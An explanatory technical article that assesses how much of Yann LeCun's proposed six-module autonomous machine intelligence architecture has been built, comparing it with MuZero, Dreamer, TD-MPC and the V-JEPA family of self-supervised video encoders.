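# How much of LeCun's autonomous machine intelligence architecture has been built

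## The 2022 proposal and what counts as building it

Yann LeCun gave the name "autonomous machine intelligence" to a kind of AI system that would learn how the world works mostly by watching it and would choose its actions by predicting their effects. LeCun, a computer scientist at New York University who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks, was then also chief AI scientist at Meta. His position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (version 0.9.2, 27 June 2022) proposes a design with six modules: perception, a world model, a cost, an actor, a short-term memory and a configurator. It reports no experiments with an assembled agent. In an interview with ZDNET, *Most of today's AI approaches will never lead to true intelligence*, LeCun called the paper a working document that he had posted on the site OpenReview to gather comments before a revision. Researchers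 have since built pieces of the design, but it is hard to say how much of it they have built, because LeCun specified some modules down to the training method and gave others little more than a name and a function.

LeCun started by asking why a teenager can learn to drive in about 20 hours, while self-driving systems still drove less reliably after millions of trials in virtual environments and a great deal of human labelling and hand-written behaviour. He guessed that people and many animals have a world model, an internal model of how things behave. A new driver, for example, knows without trying it that a car going too fast into a bend will skid.

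LeCun posed three questions for AI research. How can a machine learn to represent the world, predict it and act in it largely by observation, given that real-world trials are expensive and sometimes dangerous? How can it reason and plan in ways that are compatible with gradient-based learning? How can it learn to represent what it perceives and intends to do at multiple levels of abstraction and time scales?

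The second question concerns how to reconcile reasoning with the way neural networks learn. A neural network learns by using a gradient to work out which direction to change each of its adjustable numbers to lower the error, then shifting each number a little in that direction. This works only if every step of the computation is differentiable, meaning that a small change in the input produces a small, calculable change in the output. Reasoning with logical symbols, the older tradition in AI, mostly lacks that property. LeCun proposed treating reasoning and planning as a search for the actions with the lowest cost, and making every module differentiable so that gradients can guide the search.

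### Six modules and what passes between them

The modules mostly exchange state representations (or latent states). A state representation is a list of numbers that an encoder, which is a neural network, produces from an observation such as a camera image. A good representation keeps what helps with prediction and drops the rest. *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation between LeCun and the Google executive James Manyika, illustrates this with the ideal gas law, which gives the pressure of a gas from a few quantities such as its temperature and ignores the position and speed of every molecule.

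| Module | Takes in | Puts out |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Signals from cameras and other sensors | An estimate of the current state of the world |
| World model | A state and a proposed action | The state that would follow, or several plausible ones; also estimates of what perception missed |
| Cost | A state, either current or predicted | One number, the energy, that says how undesirable the state is |
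| Actor | The current state, and the cost of candidate actions | A sequence of actions, the first of which goes to the motors |
| Short-term memory | States and their costs | Those states and costs again, when another module queries it |
| Configurator | The task, and signals from all the other modules | Adjustments to perception, the world model, the cost and the actor |

The agent's cost is the sum of two parts. The designer sets the first, the intrinsic cost, and training never changes it. For a robot, it might rise when a joint takes too much force or the battery runs low. The second part, the critic, learns to predict future intrinsic cost. LeCun insisted on a fixed intrinsic cost because he feared that the agent would drift uncontrollably towards bad behaviour if learning could alter its basic drives.

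LeCun considered the world model the most complex part of the architecture, and training it arguably the main obstacle to real progress in AI over the coming decades. The agent has a single world model, which the configurator adapts to each task so that knowledge from one task can be used in another.

### One planning cycle, with a cup

LeCun described Mode-2, in which the system plans before acting, as a sequence of seven steps. Suppose a robot arm has to carry a cup to a tray 30 centimetres away and can move it at most 10 centimetres at a time. A real representation holds hundreds of numbers or more, but to keep the arithmetic simple, the state here is a single number, the distance the cup has travelled. The cost is the square of the distance left.

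1. **Perceive.** The encoder turns the camera image into the state *s*[0], which is 0. The cost module computes the cost of that state, 30² = 900, and stores it.
2. **Propose.** The actor puts forward a sequence of actions, say three moves of 5 centimetres.
3. **Simulate.** The world model predicts the state after each move by applying *s*[t+1] = Pred(*s*[t], *a*[t]) again and again, each prediction serving as the starting point for the next. It gets 5, 10 and 15.
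4. **Evaluate.** The cost module scores the predicted states and adds up the scores: 25² + 20² + 15² = 1,250.
5. **Improve.** The actor looks for a cheaper sequence. The gradient helps here: an extra centimetre on the first move would lower the total by about 120, and on the last move by only about 30, because the first move shifts every later position. After some rounds of steps 2 to 5 the actor arrives at three moves of 10 centimetres, with a total of 20² + 10² + 0² = 500, the best that the arm's limits allow.
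6. **Act.** The arm carries out the first move only, or the first few, and the cycle starts over with a fresh image.
7. **Store.** The states and their costs go into short-term memory, where they can later serve to train the critic.

Throwing away two thirds of a good plan looks wasteful until something goes wrong. Say the gripper slips and the cup travels 8 centimetres when the model predicted 10. The next image shows this, and the next plan starts from 8. Engineers call the method model-predictive control: plan a sequence of actions with a model, carry out the first few, observe, and plan again. LeCun traced its ingredients to the optimal control theory of the 1950s and said plainly that Mode-2 is essentially the same procedure, except that his agent learns the world model and the cost. (The formula in step 3 would come from an engineer in the classical case and from training data in his.)

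In *World Models* (LeCun, 2026), the slides of a lecture at Brown University on 1 April 2026, LeCun still advised researchers to give up reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards by trial and error, in favour of model-predictive control. He recommended using reinforcement learning only to correct the world model or the critic when a plan fails to produce the predicted outcome.

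Mode-1 skips nearly all of this. A policy network, which is part of the actor, maps the state directly to an action, *a*[0] = A(*s*[0]), so the agent acts without first simulating outcomes or comparing alternatives. The cost module still records how bad the current state is, and the world model may make a single prediction so that the agent can learn from how it differs from the next observation. LeCun modelled the two modes on the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's System 1 (fast intuition) and System 2 (slow deliberation).

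Each mode has a weakness that the other covers. In Mode-1, the path from an action to its cost runs through the physical world, so the agent can't compute a gradient along it. It would have to try many slightly different actions to find the one with the lowest cost, which is slow and can break things. Mode-2 avoids this by using a differentiable model of the table and cup. But planning ties up the agent's one world model, so the agent can plan for only one task at a time, whereas several policy networks can run at once. LeCun therefore proposed using Mode-2 to train the policy network. The agent plans a good sequence of actions, then adjusts the network until its output is close to the plan. With enough practice, the arm can handle cups without planning, and when it still needs to plan, the policy provides a better first proposal for step 2.

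### Learning to predict: JEPA and collapse

All of this requires a world model whose predictions are good enough to plan with. LeCun thought it hopeless to get one by training a network to predict the next frames of video, because video is too rich in detail. Nobody can predict the exact texture of a carpet or the ripples on a pond, and a network that tries uses its capacity on details that don't matter to the task. In *A Path Towards Human-Level AI*, slides for an April talk, LeCun (2022) added that a network that must give a single answer when several futures are possible predicts their average, which in pixels is a blur.

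His alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, a model that predicts the representation of a missing or future input and never the input itself. Take *x* to be the video before the arm moves and *y* the video just after. One encoder turns *x* into a representation *s*ₓ, another turns *y* into *s*ᵧ, and a predictor tries to get from the first to the second. Training lowers the prediction error

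E(*x*, *y*, *z*) = D(*s*ᵧ, Pred(*s*ₓ, *z*)),

where D measures how far apart two representations are. The encoder of *y* is free to leave out the grain of the table. What remains uncertain and still matters goes into *z*, a latent variable, an extra input to the predictor that stands for what cannot be known from the present: one value of *z* might give the future in which the grip holds, another the future in which the cup slips. LeCun calls E an energy too, though it measures how badly a prediction fits and says nothing about how undesirable a state is. For planning, the predictor also needs the action as an input, and that version is an action-conditioned predictor.

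Because the encoders can leave out information, training that only minimized prediction error could reach zero error by having them turn every input into the same list of numbers. A cup on the tray and a cup in pieces on the floor would then have the same representation, which would be useless for planning. This failure is called collapse. The latent variable can also cause it. If *z* holds as many numbers as *s*ᵧ, the predictor can make no use of *s*ₓ and copy *z* to its output, so for any future, some value of *z* gives a perfect prediction.

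Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022), a post that previewed the proposal four months before the paper, gives four training criteria to prevent this. The representation of *x* should carry as much information as possible about *x*, the representation of *y* should carry as much as possible about *y*, the representation of *y* should be easy to predict from that of *x*, and the predictor should use as little information as possible from *z*. VICReg, a training method of the time, addresses the first two by keeping every component of the representation varying across a batch of examples and discouraging the components from duplicating one another.

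Contrastive methods were an established alternative. They show the network mismatched pairs along with matching ones and train it to assign the mismatched pairs a high energy. LeCun argued against relying on them because, in the worst case, the number of mismatched examples they need grows exponentially with the length of the representation. By 2026, his slides listed two groups of working remedies: distillation, where one copy of the network supplies the targets for another, and methods that increase the information content directly.

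LeCun's answer to the question about levels of abstraction was to stack JEPAs. A lower JEPA makes detailed predictions over short spans. An upper one takes the lower one's representations as input, drops more detail and predicts further ahead. In planning, the upper level's "actions" are subgoals, or conditions for the lower level to satisfy. The 2026 slides give the example of a trip from a New York office to Paris. Shortening the distance to Paris sets the subgoal of reaching the airport, which sets the subgoal of getting down to the street and into a taxi.

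### What LeCun left open

LeCun writes that almost all of the paper's ideas have appeared elsewhere in some form, and that he is proposing a way to put them together rather than claiming priority for any of them. Later in the paper he lists what he thinks may be original, including the overall architecture in which all modules are differentiable, the hierarchical JEPA, the family of non-contrastive training methods, and the use of the hierarchy for planning under uncertainty. Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist who was publishing on neural world models in 1990, objects that the paper rehashes essential work from 1990 to 2015 without citing it.

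The list of missing pieces in section 8.1 is more useful for judging progress. Its first item is whether anyone can build a hierarchical JEPA and train it from video. Other kinds of hierarchical systems already existed in 2022, so the common remark that hierarchy is unbuilt was too sweeping even then. LeCun's review of earlier work mentions a 2014 proposal by Wayne and Abbott for a stack of trained forward models, in which each layer sets intermediate goals for the one below. It also mentions Director, a 2022 system with a hierarchical world model, trained end to end by reinforcement learning. He still called hierarchical planning a largely unsolved problem.

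LeCun knew that training must limit how much information latent variables carry, and he named four ways to do it (making them discrete, short, sparse or noisy), but he did not know which would work best. He also had no mechanism for an agent to run through the alternatives that the latent variables represent. People do this without effort when they look at a Necker cube, a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations.

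Every module is differentiable, so the actor could in principle search for actions by following gradients, but this may be very difficult in practice. Where the choices are discrete or the cost changes abruptly, as when a cup tips over, the actor may need another kind of search, and LeCun did not prescribe one. He called the details of the short-term memory "somewhat fuzzy", in particular how the agent would use it to hold beliefs about the state of the world, and warned that getting such a memory to work for complex planning might be difficult.

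LeCun called the configurator the "most mysterious" module. It is supposed to break a complex task into subgoals and set up the agent for each in turn, but he did not specify how it would do this or learn to. The April 2022 slides already had the heading "Configurator?".

In February 2022, Meta AI named three things that were still undefined: how to train the critic, how to build and train the configurator, and how to use the memory. The June paper describes a procedure for training the critic but still lists the other two as open. The critic retrieves from memory an old state and the intrinsic cost that the agent met some time later, and learns to predict the cost from the state. LeCun expected the remaining work to take many years and allowed that some flaws might have no solution within the design. Nearly four years later, when he had left Meta and was executive chairman of AMI Labs, he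 was still citing the 2022 paper and presenting the complete architecture as a long-term vision.

### Three tests

People who disagree about whether a module "exists" often agree on the facts but define "exists" differently. Three tests distinguish these definitions.

A module is **present** if some working system has it. This standard is deliberately low. Any robot that turns camera images into a representation has a perception module of some kind.

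A component is **as specified** if its builders made it the way LeCun described. A world model that generates future video frame by frame is present but not as specified, because he wanted predictions in representation space. The 2026 slides list video generation systems among the things world models should not be. A cost function that changes with training also fails as an intrinsic cost, however well the robot behaves. The test is looser where LeCun's description is less detailed. He gave the configurator duties but only a few suggestions about mechanism, so a system that performs those duties by some other mechanism has a fair claim to pass.

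A module is **joined** if it runs together with the other modules in one agent. LeCun disclaimed credit for the separate ideas, so this test bears most directly on what he did propose. An excellent encoder from one laboratory and an excellent critic from another do not make an agent that plans. Joining is also a matter of degree, and it matters which modules ran together. A robot arm that perceives, predicts and plans, but has no memory and takes its goal from a person, joins three or four of the six.

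Whether the agent ran in a simulator or on a physical robot is a separate question that can affect how much weight a pass deserves. In a simulator, a dropped cup does no damage and the scene resets instantly. LeCun's first question arose because real trials are expensive and dangerous, and he noted that simulation is often inaccurate for grasping and handling objects, which the cup example requires. A full verdict on a module might therefore be that it is present but not as specified, and is joined to perception and the actor, but only in simulation.

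## MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC

Before LeCun published his paper, researchers in reinforcement learning, a field he advised others to give up, had already combined three parts of his design in one agent: a learned world model, a critic and an actor. After each action, the agent receives a number called the reward, usually from a game or a simulator. It tries to maximize the return, which is the sum of future rewards, with a reward *n* steps away multiplied by γⁿ, where the discount γ is slightly below 1. The critic predicts the return from a given state, and this prediction is called the state's value. LeCun uses costs instead of rewards, but a cost is a reward with its sign reversed, so the terms translate fairly directly.

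*From Generation to Simulation* (Wang, Deng et al., 2026) traces this line of work to a 2018 system by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber. One network compressed each image into a short list of numbers, another predicted the next list, and a small controller learned to act inside those predictions. MuZero and the first Dreamer followed in 2019. TD-MPC came out in March 2022, three months before LeCun's paper.

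### MuZero: looking ahead without the rules

DeepMind's program AlphaZero reached superhuman strength at Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess) by searching through possible moves, but it needed a simulator that knew the rules. Its successor MuZero, which Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019) introduced, replaces the rules with three networks:

- The representation network turns recent observations into a state, *s*[0]. For Go it reads the last 8 board positions, and for an Atari video game the last 32 frames with the actions that led to them.
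- The dynamics network takes a state and a candidate action and returns a reward and the next state: *r*[k], *s*[k] = g(*s*[k−1], *a*[k]).
- The prediction network takes a state and returns a policy, meaning a probability for each action, and a value: *p*[k], *v*[k] = f(*s*[k]).

Before each move, MuZero grows a tree of possible futures from *s*[0] by a method called Monte Carlo tree search. One pass down the tree is a simulation. At every state already in the tree, the search picks the action with the best score, which is the average return it has found behind that action plus a bonus. The bonus is larger for actions that the policy favours and shrinks as the search tries them more often. When the path reaches an untried action, the dynamics network computes the new state and the prediction network gives its policy and value. The search then passes the result back up. If the new state lies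 three actions deep, the whole path is worth

*r*[1] + γ*r*[2] + γ²*r*[3] + γ³*v*[3],

and the averages along the path change accordingly. After 800 simulations in a board game, or 50 in Atari, MuZero picks an action, favouring those that the search visited most. It then observes what happens and searches again. This is Mode-2 with a tree in place of gradients.

For training, MuZero goes back to a stored position, applies the dynamics network to the next five actions that the agent really took, and lowers the loss

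ℓ = Σₖ [ ℓʳ(*u*[k], *r*[k]) + ℓᵛ(*z*[k], *v*[k]) + ℓᵖ(π[k], *p*[k]) ] + *c*‖θ‖².

Each of the first three terms measures the gap between a target and a prediction. The reward target *u* is the reward from the game. The value target *z* is the final result in a board game; in Atari it is the reward collected over the next several steps plus the search's estimate of later reward. The policy target π is the share of visits each action received in the search. The last term keeps the network's weights θ small. No term requires the state to resemble the board or the screen, so the network can keep whatever helps it predict these quantities.

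MuZero trains its policy to imitate the search, which itself starts from the policy. More than two years later, LeCun proposed much the same method for training the Mode-1 network on plans from Mode-2.

MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero at Go and matched it at chess and shogi. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, against 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which had no world model. MuZero beat R2D2 in 42 of the games. It needed 20 billion frames per game, which is more than ten years of play at 60 frames a second. A version that reused old games by searching them again reached a median of 731% from 200 million frames, or about 39 days of play. Both took far longer than the 20 hours of practice in LeCun's example of a teenager learning to drive.

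Lookahead helped MuZero more in Go than in Atari. In Go, MuZero kept getting stronger with up to 10 seconds of search per move, although it had trained with about a tenth of a second. In Atari, the gains levelled off at around 100 simulations, and the policy played well with almost no search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the learned model is less accurate in Atari. Their dynamics network is deterministic, so it gives one next state for each action, and they left chance events for later work.

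### Dreamer: practising in imagination

The Dreamer agents, which Danijar Hafner and his co-workers have developed since 2019, build chance into the state. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version. Its state has two parts. The recurrent part *h*[t] is a running summary, which a network computes from the previous state and action. The random part *z*[t] is a draw from a probability distribution, and Dreamer has two ways to get that distribution:

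*z*[t] ~ q(*z* | *h*[t], *x*[t]) when it has the current image *x*[t],

*z*[t] ~ p(*z* | *h*[t]) when it has to guess without one.

If the gripper sometimes fails to hold LeCun's cup as it closes, Dreamer's predictor p can assign a probability of 0.9 to "held" and 0.1 to "slipping", so the outcome can vary between imagined futures. MuZero's dynamics network would predict only one outcome.

The world model learns by lowering the sum of three losses, *L*(pred) + *L*(dyn) + 0.1 × *L*(rep). The first is

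*L*(pred) = −ln p(*x*[t] | *h*[t], *z*[t]) − ln p(*r*[t] | *h*[t], *z*[t]) − ln p(*c*[t] | *h*[t], *z*[t]),

which is low when the model can redraw the image from the state, predict the reward, and predict whether the episode continues (*c* is 1 if it does and 0 if not). The other two both measure how far the guess p lies from the informed distribution q. *L*(dyn) moves the guess towards q, and *L*(rep), with its small weight, moves q towards the guess, which makes states easier to predict. Pushed too far, that would produce something like collapse, with states that are trivial to predict and say little about the image. So Dreamer switches both losses off whenever the gap falls below a fixed floor.

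Once the model can predict, the actor practises inside it. Dreamer takes a state from stored experience, the actor picks an action, the model draws the next state without any image, and this repeats for 16 steps. The model attaches a reward to each state and the critic attaches a value. Working backwards from the end, Dreamer then computes a target return for every step:

*R*[t] = *r*[t] + γ*c*[t] ((1 − λ)*v*[t] + λ*R*[t+1]), with *R*[T] = *v*[T].

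The constant λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far each target relies on the critic's value as against the rewards imagined further along. The value at the last step stands in for everything after it, so a 16-step dream can still reflect rewards that lie thousands of steps ahead. The critic learns to predict *R*. The actor lowers

−Σ [ (*R*[t] − *v*[t]) / max(1, *S*) · ln π(*a*[t] | *s*[t]) + η*H* ],

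which makes an action more likely when its return beat the critic's expectation and less likely when it fell short. *S* is the spread of returns, so the same settings work whether a game pays in single points or in thousands. *H* rewards the actor for keeping its choices varied.

Dreamer 3 does no lookahead at run time, so in LeCun's terms it acts in Mode-1 and uses its world model only to train the actor. Training in the model spares it physical trials, which LeCun wanted to avoid by planning.

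Hafner and colleagues tested Dreamer 3 on more than 150 tasks in eight domains, including Atari, simulated robot control and 3D mazes. They used the same settings for every task but trained new networks from scratch each time. On Atari, Dreamer 3 outperformed MuZero with a fraction of the computation.

Dreamer 3's best-known result comes from Minecraft, where a player has to find or craft twelve items in sequence to get a diamond. This takes experienced people about 20 minutes. Every Dreamer 3 agent trained found diamonds within 100 million steps, or roughly 58 days of game time, using one graphics processor for nine days. Earlier agents had needed human recordings or a hand-designed curriculum. But finding a diamond at some point in training doesn't show that an agent can find one reliably. *TransDreamerV3* (2025), a follow-up with a different memory network, describes Dreamer 3 as solving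 the task only occasionally and suggests that its recurrent state may forget too much over long episodes.

Dreamer has also been used outside simulation. Wang and colleagues cite DayDreamer, which learned online on a physical robot, and MoDem-V2, a related agent that did the same for tasks with a lot of contact between robot and object.

#### Dreamer 4: learning from recordings

With Dreamer 4, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, tried to get diamonds without letting the agent play at all during training. They had 2,541 hours of recorded play by contractors. Training went through three phases:

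1. A tokenizer learns to compress video frames, with patches missing, into representations from which it can redraw the whole frames. A large network then learns to predict each frame's representation from the preceding ones and the actions.
2. Hafner and colleagues add a policy and a reward predictor for 20 tasks such as mining a log. The policy starts by copying the contractors.
3. The policy practises in imagination, while a critic learns from the same kind of target return as in Dreamer 3.

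The policy loss in phase 3 uses only the sign of *R* − *v*. With *D*⁺ the imagined states where the outcome was at least as good as the critic expected, and *D*⁻ the rest, it is

0.5 · mean over *D*⁻ of ln π(*a*|*s*) − 0.5 · mean over *D*⁺ of ln π(*a*|*s*) + 0.3 · mean of KL(π ‖ π₀).

The last term grows as the policy moves away from π₀, the copy of human behaviour that phase 2 produced. This keeps the policy out of situations the recordings never covered, where the model's predictions are probably wrong.

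In 1,000 test episodes of 60 minutes each, Dreamer 4 made a stone pickaxe more than 90% of the time, made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time, and got diamonds 0.7% of the time. No earlier agent had obtained diamonds by learning from recordings alone. An imitation policy built on the vision-language model Gemma 3 made the iron pickaxe 11% of the time. During the test, Dreamer 4 got its subgoals from a fixed list of prompts that specified which of the 20 tasks to attempt next.

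Dreamer 4's world model needed few action labels. Hafner and colleagues trained it on all the video but gave it the mouse and keyboard actions for only 100 hours of it. On each of two image measures, the model still achieved at least 85% of the gain in prediction accuracy that it got with all the actions. This may be the figure in the Dreamer series most relevant to an argument about learning mostly by observation. However, the model takes longer to sample from than its predecessors, according to *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview text that now covers Dreamer 4.

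### TD-MPC: short plans with a value at the end

TD-MPC plans at run time, as MuZero does, but for continuous actions such as moving robot joints, where a search can't list every option. *Temporal Difference Learning for Model Predictive Control* (Hansen, Wang and Su, 2022) combined model-predictive control with a critic because long plans take a lot of compute and accumulate errors, while short plans leave out later rewards.

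Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching a door 20 steps away and nothing before that, and it can afford to plan only 5 steps. Every 5-step plan then scores zero, and the planner can't tell walking towards the door from walking away. If it adds the critic's value for the state where the plan ends, the two come apart. With γ = 0.99, a state 15 steps from the door is worth 0.99¹⁵, or about 0.86, and a state 25 steps away about 0.78. After discounting for the 5 steps in between, the good plan scores 0.82 and the bad one 0.74. TD-MPC scores every candidate plan in this way:

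φ = Σₜ γᵗ R(*s*[t], *a*[t]) + γᴴ Q(*s*[H], *a*[H]), with *s*[t+1] = Pred(*s*[t], *a*[t]).

R is a network that predicts the reward for one step, Q is the critic, and the sum covers the *H* steps of the plan, five by default. Hansen and colleagues also tested a planner that had a perfect simulator and a horizon of 10, but no critic. It did well on walking tasks but failed on tasks where rewards were rare.

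At each step, the planner samples 512 action sequences, scores them with its world model and shifts its sampling towards the best ones. It repeats this six times, then carries out the first action. A policy network also proposes a few sequences, and these influence the search only if they score well. In LeCun's architecture, the policy network likewise supplies a first proposal.

The encoder (Enc), the predictor, R and Q all learn together from one loss, summed over several predicted steps:

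*c*₁ (R(*s*[t], *a*[t]) − *r*[t])² + *c*₂ (Q(*s*[t], *a*[t]) − *r*[t] − γQ′(*s*[t+1], π(*s*[t+1])))² + *c*₃ ‖Pred(*s*[t], *a*[t]) − Enc′(*o*[t+1])‖².

The first term trains the reward predictor. The middle term trains the critic to match the reward just received plus the critic's own estimate one step later. This method is called temporal difference learning, and it gives TD-MPC the first half of its name. The last term compares the predicted state with the encoding of the agent's actual next observation. The primes mark copies of the networks that change more slowly, which keeps the targets stable. The model has no decoder and isn't trained to reconstruct images.

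TD-MPC matched or beat the alternatives on most of 92 simulated control tasks, with the largest gains on the bodies that were hardest to control. It was the first documented agent to solve the "Dog" tasks, which require controlling 38 action dimensions at once. It learned more slowly than two rival agents on one task where the reward is hard to find. It generally performed worse when it acted from its policy network alone instead of planning.

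*TD-MPC2* (Hansen, Su and Wang, 2023) scaled up the method. Enlarging the original agent and its dataset without other changes had often made it perform worse. TD-MPC2 made training steadier and limited how the numbers in a state can vary, and a single configuration then handled 104 tasks from four simulated benchmarks. One agent with 317 million parameters learned 80 of them, across different robot bodies, using a task code supplied with each observation. Most of these tasks give the agent readings such as joint angles, and only ten of the tests on one benchmark used camera images.

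Newt, a successor to TD-MPC2, trains one world model on hundreds of tasks and takes instructions in language (*Representation Learning Enables Scalable Multitask Deep Reinforcement Learning*, 2026). *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still ranks TD-MPC2 among the strongest model-based agents for continuous control, but lists robustness, reliability in deployment and transfer between tasks as open problems.

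### Four differences from LeCun's design

MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC each have perception, a world model, a trained critic and an actor, and run them together. They differ from LeCun's specification on four points. One could argue that each is only a difference of degree, but the argument is stronger for some points than for others.

**They need a reward.** Somebody has to score every step, which is hard outside a game. Hafner and colleagues give the difficulty of providing rewards in real time as one reason for training Dreamer 4 offline. LeCun's group builds models that do without a reward. In *A Lightweight Library for Energy-Based Joint-Embedding Predictive Architectures* (Terver, Balestriero and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-authored, the training loss contains no reward, and the agent plans by reducing the distance between predicted states and the encoding of a goal image. But the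 negative of that distance is also a reward, and Terver and colleagues search for actions with the same family of sampling planner as TD-MPC. Dreamer 4 also narrows the gap, since its world model learns from video before any reward is introduced. The reply therefore mostly holds here, and the remaining difference is when the reward enters and who provides it.

**Reward or reconstruction shapes the representation.** TD-MPC2 is very close to a JEPA in form. One term of its loss, which Hansen and colleagues call "joint-embedding prediction", is LeCun's prediction error with an action as the extra input. The reward and value terms are also important, because if every reward were zero, an encoder that gave all observations the same state could minimize the entire loss. Nonzero rewards rule out that solution, whereas a JEPA needs something like VICReg to do so.

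They also narrow what the model learns. When Hansen and colleagues trained the original TD-MPC to make a simulated body walk and then moved it to running, the encoder transferred well, but the predictor had learned more task-specific behaviour. They expected a general-purpose model to gain more from unrelated tasks in the same environment. LeCun wants one world model to serve every task, so a task-specific predictor does not fit his design.

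Dreamer is further from LeCun's architecture. Its predictor works on latent states, as he proposes, but its encoder learns by reconstructing images, which he thinks wastes capacity on detail. When Hafner and colleagues stopped the reconstruction signal from shaping Dreamer 3's representations, performance suffered far more than when they stopped the reward and value signals. The standard agent therefore relies mainly on reconstruction to learn its representations, which seems to be more than a difference of degree from LeCun's design. *MuDreamer* (2024) tries to do without reconstruction.

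**The critic predicts external reward.** LeCun's critic predicts future intrinsic cost, which a fixed module inside the agent computes. In MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC, the critic predicts reward that comes from outside the agent. This difference matters little on its own, because a game's designer fixes its scoring just as a robot's designer would fix a penalty for overloaded joints, and the mathematics of the critic is nearly identical. It matters more at planning time, because MuZero and TD-MPC score imagined futures with a *learned* reward predictor, and Dreamer trains its actor on the rewards one predicts. If that predictor is wrong about some unusual state, a planner looking for high scores will tend to find the mistake. LeCun requires that training never change the intrinsic cost, and a learned reward predictor fails that condition.

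**Most of these agents learn one task or a fixed set.** MuZero and Dreamer 3 were trained separately on each task, and Hafner and colleagues listed a single world model across domains as future work. Later agents share one network across more tasks, with 80 in TD-MPC2 and hundreds in Newt. A shared network can still do worse than specialists on some tasks. *One Model for All Tasks* (2025) compared a single agent, ScaleZero, with specialists trained on each of 26 Atari games. ScaleZero had the higher mean score but the lower median, because it did badly on a few games with unusual mechanics or rewards that are hard to find.

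LeCun wants the configurator to set up one model for a task the model was not trained on, which is also different from adding tasks to the training set. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) provides data for testing that ability, with 427 hours of video covering 210 control tasks, 10 of which were held out of pretraining. All 210 tasks, including the 10 held out, have reward labels.

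## Perception: estimating the state of the world

The encoders in MuZero, Dreamer and TD-MPC learn from rewards or from reconstructing images, usually inside the game or simulator where the agent will act. Since 2022, LeCun and his colleagues have trained encoders by observation alone, on ordinary pictures and internet video. These encoders are the closest match to the perception module he described.

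### Filling in hidden video

I-JEPA, a 2023 image model, was the first in the series. During training, it receives part of a picture and predicts the representations of the missing regions. According to *VJEPA* (2026), which describes a probabilistic variant distinct from V-JEPA, I-JEPA showed that an encoder can learn features that follow the content of a picture without reconstructing pixels. *Revisiting Feature Prediction for Learning Visual Representations from Video* (2024) introduced V-JEPA, which does the same with video. V-JEPA was trained on this task alone, then frozen and tested on recognizing actions and images. It did especially well on tasks that depend on fine motion, where large models trained on internet images fell short.

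For the successor, Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, cut each clip into blocks 2 frames long and 16 by 16 pixels wide. A 16-frame clip at 256 by 256 pixels gives 8 × 16 × 16 = 2,048 blocks. Training removes some of them, and the encoder E turns each remaining block into a list of numbers. The predictor P takes these lists, plus placeholders Δ that mark where blocks are missing, and guesses the representation of each missing block. A second encoder, the target encoder E̅, processes the whole clip and supplies the answers. Training lowers

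‖P(Δ, E(*x*)) − sg(E̅(*y*))‖₁,

where *x* is the clip with blocks missing, *y* is the full clip and ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute differences. The "stop-gradient" sg tells the training procedure to treat the answers as fixed. If the missing blocks show a hand closing on a cup, the predictor has to work out from the approach that something like a grasp belongs there.

Assran and colleagues trained the V-JEPA 2 encoders, which have up to a billion parameters, on more than a million hours of video. To test an encoder, they froze it and trained a small network, called a probe, to predict the answer from its representation. V-JEPA 2 reached 77.3% on Something-Something v2, a test of motion understanding. On Epic-Kitchens-100, a test of predicting what a person in a kitchen will do next, its recall within five guesses was 39.7%, a 44% relative improvement on the best earlier model. Increasing the training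 set from 2 million to 22 million videos raised the average over six classification tests by only one point.

Probes are necessary because the training loss is a poor guide to the quality of the representation. *OmniRAS* (2026), which continues this kind of training on surgical video, explains that the error can fall without the representation improving, because the network is predicting its own changing outputs.

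V-JEPA 2's loss scores only the predictions for missing blocks, so nothing directly requires the representation of a visible block to describe what is at that spot. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) added a score for visible blocks and applied the loss at several intermediate layers of the encoder as well as the last. TechTalks' *Why Meta's V-JEPA 2.1 model is a massive step forward* (2026) explains that these changes tie every block's representation to its exact place and time, and help local detail reach the final layers.

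V-JEPA 2.1's recognition scores barely changed from the earlier encoder's, at 77.7% on Something-Something v2 and 40.8% on Epic-Kitchens. But Mur-Labadia and colleagues report that a real robot's grasping success rate was 20 percentage points higher than with V-JEPA 2-AC, the robot planner built on the earlier encoder. Recognition tests may therefore be a poor measure of how useful an encoder is for grasping, although V-JEPA 2.1 also benefited from a larger model and more data.

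### Two ways to prevent collapse

The V-JEPA loss alone would allow collapse, so the V-JEPA models let the target encoder change slowly, as TD-MPC does with the networks that supply its targets. Its weights are a running average of the trained encoder's weights:

new target weights = *m* × old target weights + (1 − *m*) × trained weights.

If *m* were 0.999, the target encoder would move a thousandth of the way towards the trained encoder at each step. The stop-gradient prevents training from lowering the error by changing the targets through gradients to match the predictions. The formula doesn't rule out collapse, but the method works in practice, and nobody has to specify what the representation should look like.

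The target encoder may not need updating while the main encoder trains. In *Rethinking JEPA*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) at Apple train a target encoder to predict pixels, freeze it, and then train the main encoder against it. They report that their encoders beat V-JEPA 2's in tests with the encoders frozen, and that a small, mediocre target encoder was often good enough. This complicates LeCun's case against pixel prediction, although the method predicts pixels only when training the target encoder.

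LeJEPA, which Randall Balestriero and LeCun published in 2025, does away with the target encoder. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, give its loss as

(1 − λ) × ‖*f*(*x*′) − *f*(*x*)‖² + λ × SIGReg.

Here *f* is the encoder, *x* and *x*′ are two views of the same thing, such as two nearby video frames, and λ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term pulls the two representations together. On its own it would cause collapse, so SIGReg (Sketched Isotropic Gaussian Regularization) penalizes the encoder unless its representations of many images spread out in a bell-shaped cloud of fixed width.

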